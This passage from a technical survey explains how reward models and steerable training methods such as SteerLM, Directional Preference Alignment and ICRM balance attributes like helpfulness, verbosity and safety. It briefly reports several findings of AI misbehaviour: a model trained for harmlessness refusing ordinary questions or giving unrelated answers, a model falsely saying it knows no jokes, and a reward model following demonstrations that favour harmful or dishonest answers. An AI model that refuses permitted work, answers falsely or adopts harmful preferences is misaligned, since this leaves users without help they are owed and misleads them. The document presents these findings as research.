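Averaging can't explain why the correlation for verbosity fell. NVIDIA concluded that its raters had become less influenced by wordiness, but the answers had also tripled in length, and extra detail probably adds more to a short answer than to a long one. A correlation near zero also doesn't show that raters were indifferent to verbosity. If some raters want more detail and others want less, their preferences cancel out in the average, and verbosity was the most common source of disagreement in the 50 diverging pairs.

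The remaining explanation is the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises it as an overall impression that influences judgments of individual attributes, even when there is enough evidence to judge them independently. A rater who likes an answer might give it a higher correctness score without checking the facts.

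There may be some spillover of this kind in HelpSteer2. If single raters agree at 0.79, the average helpfulness scores from two separate panels of three should correlate at about 0.92. Helpfulness and correctness, two different attributes rated by the same people, correlate at 0.94. The difference is small, and the comparison assumes that each published score is an average of three ratings. Honest mistakes could also explain the difference, since a rater who misses a factual error will rate the answer too high on both attributes.

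### Tests of the halo effect in ratings of AI answers

Unlike a correlation, an experiment can separate these explanations. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed crowdworkers some answers paired with the wrong prompts. The mismatch made these answers off topic but didn't change whether their facts were true, and the crowdworkers had instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in the mismatched answers.

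In a second experiment, the researchers had language models write in a confident or cautious tone and checked 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers reported factual errors less often than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for confident answers. A correctness head trained on ratings like these would learn to reward confidence.

Hosking and colleagues suggest that precise instructions, plenty of examples and trained raters would reduce the halo effect. NVIDIA provided all three, so the effect may be weaker in its ratings, but its raters gave all the scores for an answer in the same task. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) describes a stricter method, in which crowdworkers rated quality and naturalness separately, and those rating naturalness didn't see the input the text was supposed to express.

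More recent evidence suggests that people do tell attributes apart to some extent. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed ratings that 1,396 people gave to answers from 21 language models. Participants had first stated how much each of seven attributes mattered to them. Models that did well on one attribute tended to do well on all of them, which could reflect a halo effect or real differences in quality. But people who cared most about an attribute gave higher scores to models that others had rated highly on it. The link disappeared when the researchers matched each priority with ratings of a different attribute.

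The same study found that people saw longer answers as more "factual and informative". The wording makes this hard to interpret, since a longer answer may well be more informative, but it shows how a preference for length can affect a rating whose name doesn't mention length.

### Ratings by GPT-4 in UltraFeedback

The ratings in UltraFeedback, which include truthfulness and honesty, come from OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people. Using GPT-4 is cheaper and faster than hiring a thousand people, but Wang, Dong and colleagues distrusted such ratings because nobody knew GPT-4's biases well and people often didn't check them. They also pointed out that OpenAI's terms forbid using GPT-4's output to build competing models.

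An AI rater can have a halo effect too. *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) uses factor analysis to examine 12,000 judgments by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Factor analysis is a way to find a few hidden variables behind many correlated ratings. The scores for correctness, completeness and style depended strongly on the same hidden variable, with loadings between 0.81 and 0.84 out of a maximum of 1. Safety's loading on that variable was only 0.10. GPT-4o's scores for correctness thus moved closely with its scores for style, although correctness also had a substantial loading of 0.57 on a second variable.

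Scores may correlate because good answers are both correct and well written. To account for this, Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, looked at student essays that AI models graded on five criteria, and estimated how much the scores still correlated after adjusting for the quality of the essays. When six of the cheaper models graded each criterion in a separate request, the median leftover correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, so about half of it came from grading all the criteria at once. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate requests by default for this reason. Sunkavalli found no good evidence that AI graders had a stronger halo effect than trained human graders.

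### What the choice of attributes leaves out

Even completely independent ratings would cover only the attributes that raters were asked about. Open Assistant, an earlier volunteer dataset, has ratings for quality, creativity and humour. NVIDIA's researchers dropped creativity and humour because they help in a story but can do harm in a business setting. That is reasonable for a company with business customers, though a novelist might want to keep both.

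*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), the source of the ratings that Chen, Zheng and Zhu reanalysed, covers whether an answer reflects the rater's values, summarises several viewpoints and is safe. None of these is among NVIDIA's five attributes. On a scale from 0 to 100, PRISM's participants rated the importance of safety at 80.5 on average and that of multiple viewpoints at 76.0. A reward model trained only on HelpSteer2 has no separate score for either, and changing the weights on its five scores cannot add one.

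NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 guidelines include a sixth rating for safety, which is pass or fail. An answer fails if it contains hate speech, sexually explicit content, violence or even a single curse word, or if it promotes illegal acts or stereotypes. One example answer, which says that eczema is a sign of a tainted soul, fails on safety and gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for correctness.

By the guidelines' definitions, accurate and clearly written bomb-making instructions could get a 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Only the sixth rating, for safety, would record the danger, and NVIDIA released only the other five. *HelpSteer2* gives no results for the safety ratings and doesn't say whether the answers that failed stayed in the dataset.

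NVIDIA's reward models nevertheless did well on RewardBench's safety category, which the company said may be because helpfulness and safety are implicitly linked. If so, the models' preference for safe answers is spread across the heads for other attributes, where an outsider can't read or adjust it.

BeaverTails, another dataset from 2023, has the safety labels that HelpSteer2 lacks. A developer could train a safety head on BeaverTails and a correctness head on HelpSteer2, but the two datasets contain different answers, judged by different people under different guidelines. HelpSteer2's overall helpfulness rating gives some evidence of how raters weighed its more specific ratings. There is no similar overall rating that combines correctness from HelpSteer2 with safety from BeaverTails, so the developer has to decide how much of one to give up for the other.

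## SteerLM: telling the language model which attribute scores to aim for

NVIDIA collected HelpSteer for SteerLM, a training method that uses attribute scores without adding them up. In *SteerLM*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a language model to write answers that match a list of attribute values given with the prompt. Whoever runs the model can ask for high quality and low humour, then change the values for the next prompt.

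RLHF fixes the balance between attributes during training. Dong and colleagues wanted people to be able to set that balance afterwards. They also wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, which is complicated to run. SteerLM needs only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers word by word.

### The four training steps

The first step is to train an attribute predictor, which is a reward model with several outputs. Dong and colleagues used the volunteer ratings in Open Assistant, picked seven of its 13 attributes and converted each rating to a whole number from 0 to 9. They wrote the ratings for each answer as a line of text:

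quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0

This first predictor had no separate heads. It was a language model that read a prompt and an answer and wrote out the line.

Next, the predictor relabelled the 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant, evening out differences between strict and lenient raters. It also labelled 348,600 conversations from HH-RLHF, which had no attribute ratings.

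The third step trains the policy. The line of values goes between the prompt and the answer, and the loss for one example is

loss = −log P(y | x, v)

where x is the prompt, v is the line of values and y is the answer. This is attribute conditioning: the model learns which answers go with which values. It can learn from bad answers too, because their low quality values mark them as bad.

In the last step, the policy generates new answers with the requested quality score set to 9 and the other attribute scores drawn from combinations in the training data. The predictor scores these answers, and the policy trains on them with the predicted scores in place of the requested ones, so an answer that missed its target is still a correct example for the scores it received.

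After training, the policy no longer needs the predictor. Someone just has to choose the values.

### One prompt at three settings

Dong and colleagues gave their 43-billion-parameter model the prompt "What's a good way to spend a day?" and varied the humour value.

| Humour | Answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | A long list of activities |
| 6 | A list, plus a joking reminder to brush your teeth and go to bed at a reasonable hour |
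| 9 | "By spending it with you, of course!" |

When asked for a joke, the model told one with humour set to 9. At 6 or below, it said it didn't know any. Dong and colleagues suggest this could suit a formal chatbot. But the reply was false, since the same model could tell a joke at a higher setting, so the humour value affected the accuracy of the reply as well as its tone.

### The tradeoff becomes a request

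The first section compared answer A, which scored 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety, with answer B, which scored 0.6 and 0.8. A weighted sum has to rank one above the other, but SteerLM doesn't, because users request the scores they want. A user who requests A's scores should get something like A, and one who requests B's scores should get something like B.

But a user could also request 0.9 and 0.8. If no answer to that prompt achieves both, the model has to fall short on at least one, and no weight or written rule determines which. The result depends on patterns the model learned from its training data, which are harder to inspect than Llama 2's threshold.

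In *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) adapted SteerLM to a model with 2.8 billion parameters and trained it towards answers that were both harmless and very helpful, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 as the rater. The model became less harmful by becoming less helpful, for example by refusing questions or giving unrelated answers.

The prompts didn't make this outcome inevitable. A second version used phrases such as "Harmless and very helpful" instead of numbers, and it produced 49% more answers in that category and 50% fewer harmful ones. The experiment is only weak evidence about NVIDIA's own models, which were much larger and had finer scales.

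### Results of the first two studies

Dong and colleagues tested SteerLM on 80 prompts, and GPT-4 scored its answers alongside those of ChatGPT 3.5. The 43-billion-parameter model scored 104.2% of ChatGPT's total. Rankings by 12 volunteers implied a 59% chance of beating ChatGPT, though the error ranges of the two models' ratings overlapped. SteerLM's answers were also longer, averaging 1,906 characters to ChatGPT's 1,193, and GPT-4 tends to give higher scores to longer answers.

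Most of the improvement came from the attribute values. The same base model, fine-tuned on Open Assistant without them, reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total. Adding the human ratings raised this to 96.2%. Switching to the predictor's labels later added 4.6 points, and the fourth step added 0.5.

In the HelpSteer study, Wang, Dong and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 70B. They used regression heads instead of a predictor that writes scores as text, combined the five HelpSteer attributes with four from Open Assistant, and dropped the fourth step because it improved results so little. The model scored 7.54 on MT-Bench, which has 80 two-part questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. Plain fine-tuning scored 6.29, and RLHF on HH-RLHF scored 7.21 with five times the compute. Volunteers preferred SteerLM to the RLHF model in 62.9% of comparisons and to Meta's Llama 2 chat model in 57.5%.

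Wang, Dong and colleagues also retrained the policy with one attribute left out at a time. TruthfulQA tests factual accuracy. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to another language model, and the researchers used low perplexity as a sign of coherence. Reading grade is the US school grade a text is suitable for.

| Attribute left out | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | Perplexity | Reading grade | Characters |
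|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.54 | 0.561 | 2.88 | 8.66 | 1,193 |
| Helpfulness | 7.17 | 0.575 | 3.07 | 8.57 | 1,086 |
| Correctness | 6.92 | 0.547 | 3.01 | 8.99 | 1,175 |
| Coherence | 7.13 | 0.538 | 2.97 | 8.27 | 1,170 |
| Complexity | 7.12 | 0.537 | 2.87 | 8.02 | 1,143 |
| Verbosity | 7.07 | 0.522 | 3.72 | 8.33 | 1,022 |

They concluded that SteerLM uses each attribute effectively, because removing one worsened the measure that corresponds to it. The table supports this for complexity and verbosity, whose removal had the largest effect on reading grade and length, but not for correctness or coherence. The TruthfulQA score fell more without coherence, complexity or verbosity than without correctness, and perplexity rose more without verbosity, helpfulness or correctness than without coherence.

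One likely reason is that helpfulness and correctness ratings overlap so much that the helpfulness value still carries most of the same information when correctness is removed. Someone who sees "correctness: 4" in a request therefore can't assume that this number makes the answer accurate.

### How closely answers follow the request

Both studies varied one attribute at a time and measured the effect. To test toxicity, Dong and colleagues used 100 prompts that had led earlier models to give highly inappropriate answers, and scored the new answers with Google's Perspective API, which rates toxicity from 0 to 1.

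| Attribute varied | Measure | Low setting | High setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Perspective score | 0.063 | 0.104 |
| Complexity | Reading grade | 8.49 | 9.10 |
| Verbosity | Characters | 422 | 1,125 |

Setting verbosity high made answers more than twice as long, but changing the complexity setting moved the average reading level by only about 0.6 of a school year. The difference looks larger in the published example, where the model described gravity as a force that pulls things together at low complexity and as the curvature of spacetime at high complexity.

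The average toxicity score rose each time the setting went up, from 0 to 3, 6 and 9. But even at 9 it was far below 0.5, the level above which Abadal Lloret and colleagues count a text as toxic, so a setting of 9 didn't produce the sort of answer that people would rate 9.

Neither set of results includes a direct test of whether answers requested at verbosity 2 also get a 2 from raters. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) credits SteerLM with excellent calibration, meaning a close match between requested and actual levels, but these results don't establish that. The same paper classes SteerLM as a single-attribute method, which fits how NVIDIA tested it, though the model takes several values at once.

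### SteerLM 2.0 and Bayes' rule

The original training has no step that forces the policy's answers to match the request. *HelpSteer2* introduced SteerLM 2.0 to address this. It starts from a formula for how often an ideal model would give each answer y to prompt x when asked for attribute values a:

P(y | a, x) ∝ P(a | x, y) P(y | x)

This is Bayes' rule. P(y | x) is the probability that an ordinary fine-tuned model, given no attribute values, would write the answer. P(a | x, y) is the probability, according to the reward model, that the answer has the requested values. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the products have to be scaled to add up to 1.

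Suppose a user asks for a verbose answer and there are only two possible answers, with these made-up probabilities:

| Answer | P(y given x) | P(a given x, y) | Product | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 40% |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 60% |

The request raises the long answer's share from 20% to 60%. The short answer keeps 40% because it is much more likely under the ordinary model, so even this ideal target is a compromise between the request and what the model would have written without it.

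Real prompts have too many possible answers to list, so *HelpSteer2* uses samples. The original SteerLM model writes ten answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and each answer gets a weight:

weight = P(a | x, y) P(y | x) / Q(y | a, x)

Q is the probability that the SteerLM model writes that answer. Dividing by it corrects for the fact that more probable answers turn up more often in the sample. The ten weights are then scaled to add up to 1, and training raises the probability of answers whose weight exceeds their current share and lowers the rest. In the example, if the SteerLM model wrote each answer half the time, training would raise the long one's probability from 50% towards 60%. NVIDIA ran the procedure twice, using the improved model to write the second set of samples.

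The reward model predicts a score rather than a probability, so NVIDIA spreads each prediction over nearby values with a beta distribution, a bell-like curve on a limited range. A constant of 24, chosen to match the spread in the training data, sets the curve's width. For a predicted score of 3 out of 4, the standard deviation is about 0.35 points.

This conversion affects the tradeoff between attributes. The simplest way to get one probability for a full set of values is to multiply the probabilities for the individual attributes, which is the same as adding their logarithms. The sum is a combined score that rewards closeness to the requested values instead of high values, but it still determines how much a miss on correctness counts relative to a miss on verbosity. That weighting depends on a constant chosen for statistical fit, and a user can't change it by requesting different values.

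### SteerLM 2.0 against DPO and PPO

NVIDIA compared SteerLM with two common training methods, PPO and DPO, using Llama 3 70B for all of them. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and iterative DPO repeats this with new answers ranked by a reward model. PPO and iterative DPO needed a single score, so NVIDIA gave them a weighted sum of three attribute scores.

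| Method | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.96 | 0.603 | 32.9 | 39.6 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.633 | 29.2 | 42.5 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.563 | 33.2 | 39.9 |
| SteerLM | 8.17 | 0.592 | 31.1 | 39.3 |
| SteerLM 2.0 | 8.28 | 0.591 | 29.9 | 39.1 |

SteerLM 2.0 had the best MT-Bench score. NVIDIA says this is because comparing ten similar answers to one prompt teaches the model small differences between them, which matter when a question has several requirements. But it beat PPO by only 0.15 points on 80 questions, and NVIDIA also used MT-Bench to choose which saved version of each model to report.

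On the other three benchmarks, SteerLM 2.0 scored below plain fine-tuning, though the gap is well within the margin of error on Arena Hard, which consists largely of difficult coding problems. Iterative DPO did best on Arena Hard and TruthfulQA, and PPO did best on AlpacaEval, which has mostly simple prompts. The results show that a policy can reach similar overall quality without a weighted sum, but not whether SteerLM 2.0 follows requests more closely, which was the reason for developing it.

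### Who chooses the values

Dong and colleagues present SteerLM as a way to give end users control, but most users would probably keep the defaults the developer chose. The first model's defaults were 9 for quality and helpfulness and 0 for everything else. The HelpSteer researchers set all five attributes to 4, the maximum, although answers in the dataset averaged only 1.44 for complexity and 1.53 for verbosity.

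For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA lowered the default scores for complexity and verbosity to 2, because the new dataset's answers were much longer and 2 gave better results. A user who kept the defaults would have received a different style of answer. The change also shows that the same score can mean different things in different models, since what counts as a 4 depends on the answers raters saw.

The extra training in SteerLM 2.0 narrowed the choice of scores further, to a single combination with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and the other two attributes at 2. NVIDIA acknowledged that the method should in theory sample many combinations, but it used one because its aim was to produce good answers. A user who asked for any other combination would be relying on what the model had learned from the original SteerLM training.

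That training can't cover everything either. Seven attributes with ten levels each make 10 million combinations, and the first model had about 400,000 conversations to learn from. A model can often generalise from similar requests, but this is harder when two attributes usually rise and fall together. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (2025) found a related problem in language models that follow written instructions. When asked to make a text easier or harder to read without changing its formality, Llama 3.3 tended to change the formality too.

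SteerLM can produce toxic or violent text on request, which could be useful for a game character or for safety testing. To limit misuse, Dong and colleagues suggest letting users adjust only some attributes unless they give an acceptable reason to adjust others. This precaution is sensible, but it lets the developer decide which tradeoffs users can make.

SteerLM is easier to audit than a policy trained on a fixed combined score, because anyone who can run the model can change one attribute score, keep the prompt and the other scores the same, and see how the response changes. NVIDIA released a 13-billion-parameter version, so outsiders can do this. *Directional Preference Alignment* later gave users similar control over the weight given to each attribute.

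### Steering without retraining the policy

More recent methods try to control attributes without fine-tuning the policy on labelled answers. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compares two of them on a 7-point scale. One puts the number in the prompt, such as "formality: 2/7", and the other steers the model's choice of words as it writes. Changing the setting had a stronger effect with the second method on 29 of 35 dimensions, so giving an ordinary model a number is a fairly weak form of control.

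Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, while it writes. The usual method finds the average difference between activations on texts with and without an attribute, then adds that difference, called a direction, to the activations during use. Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues (2026) show in *ORBIT* why this gets difficult with several attributes. Some directions are much larger than others and dominate the sum. Directions can also partly cancel out, as with "concise" and "expert", which had a cosine similarity of −0.45, where −1 would mean exact opposites. ORBIT instead combines the directions into one shared space and makes a single rotation within it.

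Ghasemi and colleagues tested this on three HelpSteer attributes at once, aiming to increase helpfulness and coherence and reduce verbosity. They used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 500 prompts, and GPT-4o rated the answers on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scales. MSRS and MAT-Steer are two earlier methods that learn how to combine attributes from data.

| Method | Helpfulness | Coherence | Verbosity |
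|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 3.47 | 3.68 | 2.71 |
| MSRS | 3.26 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| MAT-Steer | 3.23 | 3.46 | 2.89 |
| ORBIT | 3.47 | 3.76 | 2.50 |

ORBIT made answers slightly more concise and coherent and left helpfulness unchanged. Both learned methods did worse than no steering on helpfulness and coherence, and neither made answers more concise. Helpfulness and coherence were already close to the maximum in the HelpSteer test, leaving little room for improvement. Tone was far easier to change. In another test, ORBIT raised a model's "casual" score from 1.5 to 8.2 out of 10 and lowered its "expert" score from 7.3 to 1.4, though coherence fell from 95 to 84 out of 100. ORBIT pushes an attribute up or down, whereas SteerLM lets users ask for a specific level.

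### Building the controls in from the start

*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds the controls during pretraining, the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Its 3-billion-parameter model receives the prompt through one channel and a list of desired and undesired features through a second channel, which the text can't alter. SteerLM instead puts the attribute values in the same text as the prompt.

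For comparison, they fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an existing model of similar size, to follow a SteerLM-style list of features and levels. It responded less strongly to the requests than the new model did. A version of Pythia that received the request as a plain sentence responded more strongly than either. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had also found that words worked better than numbers, but they too used Pythia 2.8B, and larger models may handle numbers better.

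The separate channel helped most when text in the prompt worked against the requested feature. In one such test, the new model kept 92% of its steering effect, against 85% for the plain-sentence version and 73% for the SteerLM-style one. Someone who can change the network's internal activations can still weaken the steering. The method also requires a lot of compute. Castillo and colleagues estimate that labelling enough text to avoid repeating any during training would take about half as much compute as pretraining.

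The new model has 844 controls, compared with SteerLM's seven or nine, and each has a written description. The controls come from patterns that an algorithm found inside another language model, not from human ratings. When Castillo and colleagues chose controls by matching their descriptions to the behaviour they wanted, the resulting settings had a cosine similarity of only 0.03 to settings worked out from example texts, where 1 would be a perfect match. A trained correction raised this to 0.41. The descriptions alone were therefore a poor guide to which controls produce which behaviour.

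## Directional Preference Alignment: letting the user choose the weights

A SteerLM user who asks for a very helpful but very short summary of *Romeo and Juliet* may be requesting something that no answer can deliver. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) point out this problem in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* and propose Directional Preference Alignment (DPA), in which users set the weight on each attribute instead of its level. Some possible answer scores highest under any choice of weights, so users can't make an impossible request.

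DPA is also meant to help people whose tastes differ from the majority's. If two of three users prefer a long answer and the third prefers a short one, a reward model with a single score learns to score the long answer higher, and the policy then writes long answers for all three.

### The score along a direction

DPA's combined score for answer y to prompt x is

R(x, v, y) = v1 r1(x, y) + v2 r2(x, y), with v1² + v2² = 1

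Here r1 is the helpfulness score, r2 is the verbosity score, and v = (v1, v2) is the user's preference. On a graph with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and verbosity on the vertical axis, v is an arrow of length 1, so the user chooses only its direction. The user asks for shorter answers by making v2 negative.

Take two answers with made-up scores and two users, one who cares only about helpfulness and one who also wants brevity:

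| | Helpfulness | Verbosity | R for v = (1, 0) | R for v = (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 80 | 70 | 80 | 22 |
| Answer B | 70 | 40 | 70 | 32 |

The first user gets answer A and the second gets answer B. A is 10 points more helpful and 30 points wordier, so the two tie when a point of verbosity lowers the score by a third as much as a point of helpfulness raises it. This weighting corresponds to a direction about 18 degrees below the helpfulness axis.

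The scores come from a reward model built on the language model Mistral-7B. It has ten outputs, five trained on HelpSteer's attributes and five on UltraFeedback's, each rescaled to 0–100. The verbosity score is HelpSteer's. The "helpfulness" score is the plain average of four UltraFeedback attributes: instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Because the weights within that average are fixed, users can't use DPA's two weights to ask for more honesty at the expense of instruction following.

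The reward model also has two heads labelled helpfulness, one for each dataset. In Wang's model card for the reward model, a list of synonyms for "beautiful" scores 69.0 on the HelpSteer head and 46.5 on the UltraFeedback head. Different rating scales may explain some of the gap, but a user who sees only the word "helpfulness" can't tell which meaning the weight applies to.

### Training one policy for many directions

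A developer could train a separate policy for each set of weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) notes that this takes one training run and one copy of the model per preference, and that there are usually far more preferences than attributes. DPA instead trains a single policy and puts the weights in its prompt. The prompt in Wang's model card tells the model to maximise a weighted rating and has blanks for the two weights. For a direction 15 degrees below the helpfulness axis, the user fills in 97 for helpfulness and −26 for verbosity.

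The training method is rejection sampling fine-tuning, which Meta also used for Llama 2. Each round has four steps:

1. Draw five random directions for each prompt.
2. Have the current policy write 16 answers for each direction.
3. Score the answers with the reward model and keep the one with the highest R for that direction.
4. Fine-tune a language model on the kept answers, with the direction included in the prompt.

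Wang, Lin and colleagues ran four rounds, each taking about 60 GPU hours. The starting model couldn't follow numerical preferences, so they used a SteerLM model to write the answers for the first round. In every round, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the starting model. They alternated between two halves of UltraFeedback for the prompts, so that the policy wrote answers to prompts it hadn't trained on.

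Directional Preference Alignment used training directions only from the 45 degrees between (1, 0) and (0.71, −0.71). Helpfulness and verbosity scores tend to rise together, so the researchers saw no need to reward length directly. At the far end of this range, one point of verbosity cancels one point of helpfulness. A user who would give up two points of helpfulness to remove one point of verbosity has a preference outside the trained range.

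### The curve of reachable tradeoffs

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every attribute and better on at least one. The Pareto frontier is the set of options that no other option dominates. If shorter answers count as better, neither A nor B in the table above dominates the other. An answer with a helpfulness of 65 and a verbosity of 50 would be off the frontier, because B is more helpful and shorter.

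Wang, Lin and colleagues tested which tradeoffs DPA could reach by having the trained model answer 2,000 UltraFeedback validation prompts under ten directions. They plotted the average helpfulness and verbosity for each direction, producing a curve that shows how much helpfulness falls as answers get shorter. They compared this curve with results from the starting model, a SteerLM model and Zephyr-β, which other researchers had trained from the same starting model with DPO.

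DPA's curve dominated all three baselines from the first round on, and each further round moved it outward. This is good evidence that the policy learned to respond to the weights, but weaker evidence that its answers were better, because the same reward model selected the training data and scored the results. In addition, Zephyr-β had no training aimed at brevity.

On AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4 Turbo compared the models' answers to 805 prompts with reference answers. DPA still beat SteerLM but was only competitive with DPO, which it had clearly beaten when the reward model did the grading. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo and their reward model have different preferences.

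### Points that a weighted sum can miss

Changing the weights doesn't always give access to the whole frontier. Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, scored from 0 to 1:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Medium | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Short | 0.0 | 1.0 |

None of the three answers dominates another, so all three are on the frontier. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on brevity, their combined scores are w, 0.4 and 1 − w. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the medium answer never scores highest. On a graph, it is below the straight line that joins the other two. If it scored 0.6 on both attributes, it would be above the line and would score highest for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

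In *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove that weighted sums can reach every point on the frontier if the policy may choose its actions at random, but can miss some points if it may not choose at random. A policy that gives the long answer half the time and the short answer the other half averages 0.5 on both attributes, which beats the medium answer. But a user who wanted something in between still gets one extreme or the other. DPA's selection step would also never keep the medium answer, whatever the direction.

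The proof assumes that training can find any policy, but real networks have limits. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums can miss parts of the frontier even for simple two-layer linear networks. *ParetoHqD* (2025) argues that the same problem may also occur when developers train language models for several goals. DPA's measured curve can't show whether this happened, because it contains only the points that the weights reached.

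Weights also give poor control where the frontier is straight. Qiu and colleagues give an example with two actions, one scoring 0.2 and 0.8 on two attributes and the other 0.8 and 0.2. At equal weights, every mixture of the two actions has a combined score of 0.5. Any change from equal weights makes one of the pure actions best, so a user who adjusted the weights gradually could see a sudden jump from one action to the other.

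Qiu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on DPA, recommend Tchebycheff scalarization instead. It looks at how far an option falls short of the best achievable score on each attribute, multiplies each shortfall by a weight, and picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Leaving out a small constant in their formula:

loss = max( w1 (best1 − r1), w2 (best2 − r2) )

At equal weights of 0.5, the long and short answers each have a loss of 0.5 and the medium answer has a loss of 0.3, so the medium answer wins.

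### Setting the tradeoff with examples

Some people may find it easier to pick between two answers than to state a weight. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents ICRM, a reward model that scores answers by a standard inferred from examples. Its input includes a set of demonstrations, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. Replacing the demonstrations changes the scores without retraining.

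ICRM outputs a score u and a measure of confidence, neither of which represents a named attribute. The probability that answer A beats answer B is σ(u(A) − u(B)), as in Bradley-Terry training, but u also depends on the demonstrations. During training, a penalty discourages very certain predictions, most strongly when there are few demonstrations.

Hong and colleagues tested the tradeoff between answering and refusing on two parts of RM-Bench. One part has harmless prompts, where the model should prefer the response that answers, and the other has dangerous prompts, where it should prefer the refusal. They mixed demonstrations from the two parts, with the share of "should respond" examples at 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. As this share rose, accuracy went up on harmless prompts and down on dangerous ones.

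The size of the trade-off varied by dataset. Hong and colleagues measured the area under the frontier, which would be 1 for a model that could be fully accurate on both goals at once. With 32 demonstrations, a version based on Qwen3-4B reached 0.99 on RM-Bench, so almost no trade-off remained. This is probably in part because the prompt often reveals whether a refusal is appropriate. On helpfulness and safety labels from PKU-SafeRLHF, the area was only 0.40.

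The mix of examples roughly controls how often the model follows each preference. In another test, Hong and colleagues reversed the preference in a share of the demonstrations and checked how often the model followed the reversed preference on new pairs about moral dilemmas. With 64 demonstrations, that rate differed from the share of reversed demonstrations by 7.6 percentage points on average.

But a 50/50 mix of examples isn't equivalent to a weight of 0.5, because it doesn't specify how much helpfulness should offset a loss in safety. The result also depends on which examples are chosen. With one demonstration, ICRM's accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions had a standard deviation of 12.6 points across four random draws. With 64 demonstrations, it fell to 3.0. An auditor who has read every demonstration still has to run the model to learn what tradeoff they produce.

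Steering by examples brought little gain in general accuracy over an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, which averaged 70.2% on RM-Bench without demonstrations. ICRM averaged 60.5% with one demonstration and 70.8% with 64. Hong and colleagues also used ICRM to train a policy, but only for maths, so they didn't test how a policy behaves after training on a mixture of conflicting examples.

ICRM can also learn harmful preferences. When the demonstrations favoured harmful or dishonest answers, it followed them on up to 89% of new pairs. Hong and colleagues recommend restricting access to unsafe demonstrations, monitoring for misuse and keeping safety filters active whatever preferences the model infers.

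### Which choices stay with the developer

With DPA, the user chooses the weights and puts them in the prompt. An outsider can therefore trace the policy's loss of some helpfulness for brevity to two numbers and the user who chose them, which wasn't possible with Llama 2's unexplained threshold. Wang, Lin and colleagues also released the policy and the reward model, so anyone can change the two numbers and compare the answers.

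The developer still decides which attributes users can weigh and how far they can adjust the weights. DPA has no safety weight. Its suggested prompt always includes an instruction to be harmless, but Wang, Lin and colleagues warn that the policy may produce harmful content if the reward model fails to recognise it.

Adding safety as a third weight would raise a different problem. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) objects that a weighted sum lets any value compensate for any other, so enough helpfulness can always offset some harm. For priorities that should never be traded off, it recommends hard constraints or a strict order of importance. A developer could apply users' weights only to answers that pass a safety check, but would then have to set the passing score, as Meta did.

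Users may also struggle to express what they want in numbers. A weight of −26 on verbosity is hard to interpret unless the user knows that 20 points on DPA's scale equal one step on HelpSteer's 0-to-4 scale. The right weight can also change with the topic. *EXACT* (2026) gives cases in which the same person preferred detailed answers to some prompts and concise answers to others. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) proposes adapting the weights to each prompt, which spares users the effort but again takes away their choice.

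People's stated priorities are also an imperfect guide to their choices. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, participants' stated priorities were not highly correlated with how they later rated the answers or explained their choices. Participants said safety was very important, but how safe an answer seemed was only weakly related to whether they said safety had influenced their choice. They may have overstated how much they cared about safety, or most answers may have been safe enough that participants chose based on other differences.

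Wang, Lin and colleagues didn't test DPA with people who set their own weights and then judged the answers. Their results show that the policy adjusts its answers to match the weights, but not that users can find the weights that produce the answers they want.

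## ODIN: a separate length head that is thrown away

ODIN is a reward model from the University of Maryland and NVIDIA with a separate head for length. Its developers built it after several studies had found that training on human feedback made answers longer without making them much better. They discard the length head before training the policy, so that answers earn no extra reward for being longer. Length is therefore treated the same way for every user, whereas Directional Preference Alignment lets each user decide how much it should count.

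### How much of the early gain was length

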